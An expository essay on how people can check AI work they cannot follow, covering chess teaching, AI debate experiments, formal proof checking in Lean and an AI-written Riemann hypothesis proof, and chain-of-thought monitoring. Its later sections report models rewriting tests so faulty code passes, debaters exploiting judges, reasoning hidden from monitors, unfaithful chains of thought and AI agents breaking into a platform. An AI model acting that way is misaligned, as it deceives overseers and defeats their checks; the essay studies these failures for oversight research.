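Experts can sometimes learn what they had failed to see. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it helped another program choose moves and contained information missing from human games. They then found chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

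Four grandmasters, all among the world's strongest players, first tried to find the best move in such positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas:

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

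In one position, the natural move was to place a bishop on its best square at once. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then moved it to its best square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster chose the natural move, but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the calculations.

The samples are small. Three of the players had 12 positions before and 12 after, and the fourth had 16 each time and improved by only one. Together, the four went from 13 matches out of 52 to 24. Nobody practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. In that round, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a more familiar one. Even so, their comments suggest that they understood several plans they had missed at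 first.

### Are some ideas closed to people?

Chess ideas might be unusually easy to teach, and other ideas might be permanently out of reach. In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. In his example, a monkey may be able to grasp something a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp something a monkey cannot. Because human minds are also biological products, McGinn thought they probably have blind spots too, and that this explains why the relation between mind and brain seems so baffling. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel among others who have argued that some truths will always be beyond us.

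An objection is that people, unlike rats, can use language, writing and instruments to understand more. Someone who had tested only people without number words might have concluded that humans cannot understand exact large numbers. Nobody can picture a list of 5,120 numbers, but mathematicians can name the list, treat it as one object and prove things about it. The limits of an unaided brain are therefore a poor guide to what people can understand together.

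A defender of McGinn can reply that a rat with a notebook would still not understand electrons. Tools help people who can already form the right concepts, and there may be concepts we could never form. This is possible but hard to support with an example, because anyone who could describe the missing concept would already partly grasp it.

Most misjudgements of machines don't require ideas that people could never understand. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have understood the stories with more time. An idea that would take a person ten years to learn is open to people in McGinn's sense, but a judge who has to decide this afternoon can't learn it in time.

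### Choosing whom to believe

People faced a version of this problem long before computers. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how someone without specialised knowledge can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. Asking a third expert may not help, since the third may repeat the errors of one of the others. Judging the experts' arguments directly is also risky, because the better speaker may be wrong.

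Past performance is a better guide when events show whether a prediction was right. A person who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named. Eclipse predictions therefore largely avoid the critics' objection that a novice often needs expertise to tell whether an expert's earlier claims were true.

Chess ratings summarise records of this kind. Under the usual formula, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

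expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the difference in ratings. If *d* is 400, the stronger player should score 10/11, or about 91 percent. A spectator can therefore predict that the stronger player will probably win without predicting any of the moves. A spectator who could always predict the stronger player's moves could play just as well. So people can sometimes trust a machine without following its reasoning.

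A track record can also help the judge with the 1,000 questions. Suppose events later settle ten of the disagreements, chosen at random, and the machine was right on nine. The chance of exactly that result is about 38 percent with the honest machine and 0.7 percent with the one that argues for falsehoods a tenth of the time. The result should make the judge much more confident that the machine is honest.

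A machine's record on settled questions is evidence about its other answers only if the questions are similar. It could give truthful answers about eclipses, which people can soon check, and misleading ones about matters that nobody can check for 50 years. In chess, the rules determine who has won, whatever the spectators think. If a machine has learned to win people's approval, being confident that it will win it is no reason to believe its answers.

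### Debate before a less informed judge

Another remedy is to have a second machine attack the first one's argument. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for opposing answers before a person or a weaker model. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they read a debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after they consulted a single adviser. In the debate, one side always argued for the true claim, whereas the single adviser argued for the false one half the time.

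Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test on less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with a single adviser. The result supports Rahman and colleagues, but less strongly than it seems to, because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so anything that made people reconsider might have raised its score.

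Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss the debate in small groups. These participants' accuracy rose from 52.0 percent before the debate to 63.0 percent after it, and was 62.2 percent after the discussion. If people reason best in groups, as Mercier and Sperber's theory holds, the discussion should have improved accuracy, but perhaps the debate had already supplied the arguments a group would have produced. When the researchers instead combined people's separate votes, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

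Model judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest model judge did 6.3 percent better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

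Debate does not protect judges from persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style influenced at least one model judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

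Training may make this problem worse, since debaters can learn which tricks work. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate made models less likely to earn reward without doing the task properly, but the models learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers restricted them. Limiting each speech to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but such limits can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

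Debate has had some large effects on questions with definite answers. In *VeRA* (2026), a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers among 195 candidates, while a debate system accepted 3.0. The debate system also rejected fewer correct answers, 21.0 instead of 27.7. But it used up to 25 model calls per candidate, compared with one for the single judge, so the extra computation may explain part of the improvement.

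Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic model said whether it agreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it.

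Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. A good critique could include an input for which the program gave the wrong output. A judge that could not have found that input could still run the program on it and see the error.

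## Checking a proof that nobody can follow

A judge who runs a program and sees it fail doesn't need to know how the critic found the fault. Many problems likewise have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions, because the first that works is 89, the 24th prime. Anyone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a machine or a lucky guess.

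### Freivalds' test

A check can take little work even when the obvious method is to repeat the calculation. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, one multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and the product has a million entries, so the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

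Suppose a machine outputs a matrix C as the product of A and B. To test it, a person makes a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, and multiplies A by the result. The person then multiplies C by the original list. If C is correct, the two answers are the same. Each of these three steps takes only a million multiplications, so one round of the test takes 3 million.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine's C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

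| Random list | A × (B × list) | C × list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Misses the error |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Misses the error |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Finds the error |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Finds the error |

In larger matrices several errors might cancel out, but a wrong C passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2. For any wrong entry in C, changing the number that multiplies it from 0 to 1, while keeping the rest of the list the same, changes the gap between the two answers, so the gap can't be zero both times. The probability that a wrong C passes 20 rounds is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, or 6 percent of a billion. For matrices with 100,000 rows and columns, the share falls to 0.06 percent.

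The guarantee covers every wrong answer, including one designed to deceive, as long as the machine produced C before anyone chose the random lists. If the machine knew that the list would be 1, 0, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. A well-written argument could mislead Wen and colleagues' evaluators, but this test involves no argument. The test also doesn't show how the machine multiplied.

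### A long proof and a small checker

A program can check a mathematical proof too, if someone writes the proof out in enough detail. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, begins with a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". The definition says nothing about anyone understanding the list. For example:

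1. Rex is a dax.
2. If Rex is a dax, then Rex is a wug.
3. Rex is a wug.

A person who doesn't know what a dax is can still confirm line 3, because the first half of line 2 matches line 1 and the second half matches line 3. A longer proof needs more of these comparisons, but they don't get harder.

Proof assistants apply this idea to real mathematics. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, has a small component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass this kernel. A working kernel rejects a proof with even one bad step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was careless or dishonest. Readers still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the argument, however long it is.

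Formal proofs used to take enormous effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Its formal proof was 500,000 lines long and took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People had already proved that theorem on paper, so the AI was translating a known argument.

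### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition, and the disproof relied on that gap. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

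The disproof had also passed a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a separate checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after a kernel missed it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

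Independent checkers therefore help, but someone who searches for an invalid proof that two of them accept may find one even if the checkers have unrelated bugs.

Lean's developers responded by verifying a new checker, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision and proved that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is consistent. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against bugs in the software that runs con-leche.

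This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. Anyone who wants a guarantee for every guarantee will never finish, like Carroll's Achilles. But the arrangement reduces the risk, because a false theorem would have to get past several programs written in different languages. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

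### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, mathematicians had to rely on these checkers for the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

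The zeros matter because they control how prime numbers are spread out. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate at a million must be within about 550 of the actual number, and a similar limit applies to much larger numbers that nobody could check by counting.

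On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version for a family of related functions. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument.

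Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line, for eight hours every day, would take about 16 years.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published advice on judging such releases eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Buzzard's four questions. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly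 300,000 theorems.)

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement and not some other? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib |
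| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The third question matters because 17 million lines could easily hide a cheat. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom and then "prove" it in one line, or change a definition so that the theorem no longer means what it seems to. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers also worked on an exported copy containing only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

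Sutherland reports that nanoda checked the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check it because they did not support one type of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche did. These runs used large computers, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Few laptops have that much, but a university department could repeat the check in an afternoon.

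On the same day, a readable proof of the same hypothesis appeared. According to Torres, Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after its release, several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. A mathematician could follow the draft line by line, but that did not guarantee it was correct.

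### What people still had to read

The programs could not answer Buzzard's first question. Lean can prove that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's version takes two lines of code, which mean that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

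A mathematician can compare this with the textbook statement. Natural numbers in Lean start from 0, so −2(*n* + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the statement excludes 1.

Small slips can ruin a statement. Buzzard gives an example on Xena that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. His version also allows 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a library's definition accidentally made the zeta function equal 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros, and a few lines would prove the Riemann hypothesis for it.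 Mathlib includes proofs of familiar facts about its zeta function, such as that its value at 2 is π²/6, which help guard against this kind of mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because its statement is short and was in the library long before anyone had a proof. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

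People can also assume that Lean checked more than it did. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the written argument and the Lean proof that OpenAI announced for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, do not correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean proof does not support the written argument, which is what people read. The written argument is then much like a chain of thought with low faithfulness. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing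 a written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematical prose into formal code. Their theorem rules out only a method that always works, so it does not prevent people from checking a particular two-line statement.

### Whether it counts as a proof

Mathematicians soon accepted that the hypothesis was true, but some disputed what they had gained. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In the past, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which others could then learn and build on. A proof also gives people reasons to accept a theorem that don't depend on testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another, but in principle they can check a proof for themselves.

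Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). According to the four-colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and checking them by computer. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the idea of proof to allow a kind of experiment.

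Tymoczko was right that trust in a computer rests on experience, but so does trust in a person who has checked a long argument, since people lose their place and overlook mistakes. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and mathematicians relied on it although hardly anyone had read it all. In such cases they already depend on testimony. If the only question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, agreement among several independent checkers is probably better evidence than agreement among a few tired experts.

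Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity helps to separate two kinds of difficulty. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he called a process opaque to someone who does not know every step that matters for trusting its result, and essentially opaque to someone who, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) similarly contrasts proofs that nobody has read with proofs so long and strange that nobody could understand them in a lifetime.

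Alpöge's proof was opaque when he released it, but in a different way from the computation that produced "5 cents" in the bat-and-ball example. An expert can pick any line of the Lean code and see which earlier results it uses, but there are 17 million lines, and no one can keep enough of them in mind to see why they lead to the conclusion. The numbers inside a language model are harder to inspect because no rule specifies which of them should follow from which.

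The strongest complaint about a proof nobody can follow is that it doesn't help people understand why the theorem is true, and this would hold even if every checker were perfect. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the 20th century, thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and arose because people wanted to understand why it was true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians are not trying to fill "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Terence Tao quotes this passage in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Thurston had seen that human proofs can also fail to give others understanding. His own early results in one area of geometry were so hard to absorb that many researchers left the field.

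McBurnett quotes Buzzard making the same complaint about the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) explains why this troubles mathematicians as a profession. Proofs used to be a good sign that someone had understood something, so the profession rewarded proofs. When a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands, rewarding proofs no longer rewards the understanding that mathematicians wanted. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for original explanations.

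De Toffoli and Duede's case is therefore much better as an account of what mathematicians want than as a reason to doubt the theorem. Someone can decline to call the Lean code a proof in their sense and still accept that it shows the Riemann hypothesis is true. The code is a proof by Hilbert's definition, and it is more complete than any proof in a journal.

### The explanations since

People can use a truth before they understand it. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if the general version of the Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof removed that condition, and the limit of 550 on the count of primes below a million no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis either. People cannot yet apply the ideas behind the proof to other problems.

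Those who welcomed the proof expected an explanation to follow. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling the ideas would take years. On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluid flow came first, and Alpöge's proof came last.

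Mathematicians began working through the proof almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first uses advanced number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would push those sums over the limit. The third rules out zeros to the left of the line, because each would have a mirror image to the right. The last two parts use fairly familiar methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit.

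In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to a 265-page guide that he wrote with three AI systems in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 claims but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one important limit unproved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into Thorne's lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

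The formal proof has also shrunk. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty in following the proof came from its first version and not from the theorem.

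In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that many AI proofs have more comprehensible equivalents, and that length is one way to recognise them. Naming an idea once and reusing it shortens a proof, as does using known ideas from a shared library, and both can help a reader. But the shortest proof is not necessarily the clearest. Sernau also published a readable edition, which at 300,000 lines is about four times as long as the compact one.

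Machines that produce proofs may not soon be able to explain them. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) expects automatic explanation to be much harder than automatic formalisation, since a good explanation depends on the mathematical context and the reader. A program can turn formal steps into English sentences, but the result is only a wordier formal proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every test but give less insight than one would expect. A kernel can immediately check whether a proof is valid, but no program can yet check whether a reader has understood it, so training machines to explain well would have to rely on people's opinions, with all the problems that brings.

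### Where there is nothing to run

Formal checking needs an exact statement and a mechanical test of success. Some practical questions have both. A program can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, and engineers can prove that software meets its specification, as Lean's developers did with con-leche. But most questions in medicine and policy are about what will happen in the world, which does not follow from axioms.

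Experiments can test a conclusion without testing the reasoning behind it. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Their reasoning was easy to follow. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, and the drugs reduced them, so the drugs should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients who received one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The same kind of trial could test a treatment that a machine recommended for reasons no doctor could follow.

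However, a trial is a much weaker check than Freivalds' test. The difference in death rates was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.5 to 7.2. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many patients, whereas one more round of Freivalds' test halves the chance of missing an error and takes a fraction of a second. A trial can also harm the people in it, and its result applies most directly to similar patients over a similar period, which in this trial averaged ten months.

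Governments can sometimes run experiments too. In 1997, Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school. It chose at random which of 506 villages would get the payments first, so researchers could compare those villages with the others. But a government can't test a war or a new constitution this way, because either would affect the whole country.

Where experiments are impossible, people can compare predictions with events, as Goldman's novice does with eclipses. Brier's score works well for a machine that makes hundreds of forecasts about tomorrow's rain, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a machine puts the risk of a dam failing at 1 in 1,000 each year, when the true risk is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a failure is 99 percent at the machine's figure and 90 percent at the true one, so ten such years are hardly any evidence that the machine is right.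 Records from many similar dams would help, but a new technology may have no such record.

Ethics has the weakest external checks. An experiment can show what a policy does to people, but it can't show whether the benefits to some justify the harm to others. A proof assistant could confirm that a moral conclusion follows from its premises. But anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can give up a premise, as Goodman's method allows, and the proof assistant can't check whether they were right to.

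## The case for reasoning that people can read

When nobody can check a machine's answer, people may still be able to examine how the machine reached it. People who want legible reasoning may believe that it is better reasoning, that it makes machines safer, or that people deserve it when a machine's decision affects them. Each of these could be true without the others. AI developers have paid most attention to the safety argument.

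### Reading a model's aims

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a faulty program so that it passes its tests. The model could fix the fault or rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. Both produce the same report of success. The chain of thought might show which one the model did, because models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

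The argument for using this text in oversight goes roughly as follows:

1. A correct answer does not reveal what a model is trying to achieve.
2. Models have needed written steps to do hard tasks, and the most dangerous actions are probably hard.
3. People, or programs they trust, can read those steps before the model does any harm.
4. Developers should therefore keep the steps readable and make sure that something reads them.

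Correct answers don't show what a model's aims are. The judge with 1,000 questions could not tell an honest machine from one that sometimes argued for falsehoods if both were right equally often.

The claim about hard tasks is less secure. Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may need to, because the task takes more dependent steps than it can do in one pass, or it may just tend to. Oversight is safer when the model needs to write out its reasoning, since it can't do the task otherwise. Sabotaging a project without anyone noticing would probably take long planning. But they accept that some harmful actions take little thought, and that a chain of thought could look harmless while the model does the incriminating part of its reasoning elsewhere.

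Inspecting the steps in time usually requires a second program, called a monitor, that reads them and flags anything suspicious. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about 509 alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of them are justified. A person who had to investigate every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously. But false alarms matter much less if the model can easily try the task again whenever the monitor raises one.

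Monitoring also works only when it is turned on. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains why a model might write down a plan to cheat. If developers reward only the result and never the chain of thought, training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. OpenAI therefore tries not to train models on how their reasoning looks. It also hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger, since a company that shows the chain of thought to the public will want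 it to look respectable. The best evidence about a model's aims may therefore be a chain of thought that is kept from the public.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also admits that the company's ability to rely on this text is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do much more without writing anything down, as GPT-6 Astra's results on competition mathematics show.

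Other developers have noticed similar changes. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with Astra, and Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its chain of thought is still legible. The claim that hard tasks require written steps therefore describes the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026. Pachocki hopes to compensate by training monitors that also read a model's internal numbers, but he still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

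### Hints that models leave out

Even a chain of thought that people can read may be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model chose B without the hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint had probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not evidence of faithfulness.

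Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, from 39.7 percent for the least faithful model to 89.9 percent for the most faithful. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
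| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were most likely to leave out the influence of social pressure, which is also the influence a reader would find hardest to spot.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that plainer hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement or updates to the model could explain the difference. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 answers raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Some answers may also have changed by coincidence, since any small change to a question can change an answer the model gave with low confidence. These experiments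 show that unfaithful reasoning is common, but they can't establish how common it is in general.

We also learn little from faithfulness tests about tasks that require written steps. A model can follow a hint, such as a professor's advice, without any reasoning, so whether it mentions the hint depends on its tendency to explain itself. Korbak and colleagues complain that these tests rarely separate this tendency from the need to write steps down. A model might fail to mention a hint and still have to write down a 50-step plan. This is a good defence of monitoring for long plans, but it becomes weaker as models learn to do more in one pass, without writing the steps down.

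Young also searched the models' text for words connected with the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what the chain contains. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

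### Four pairs of stockings

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

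In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the average rate of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

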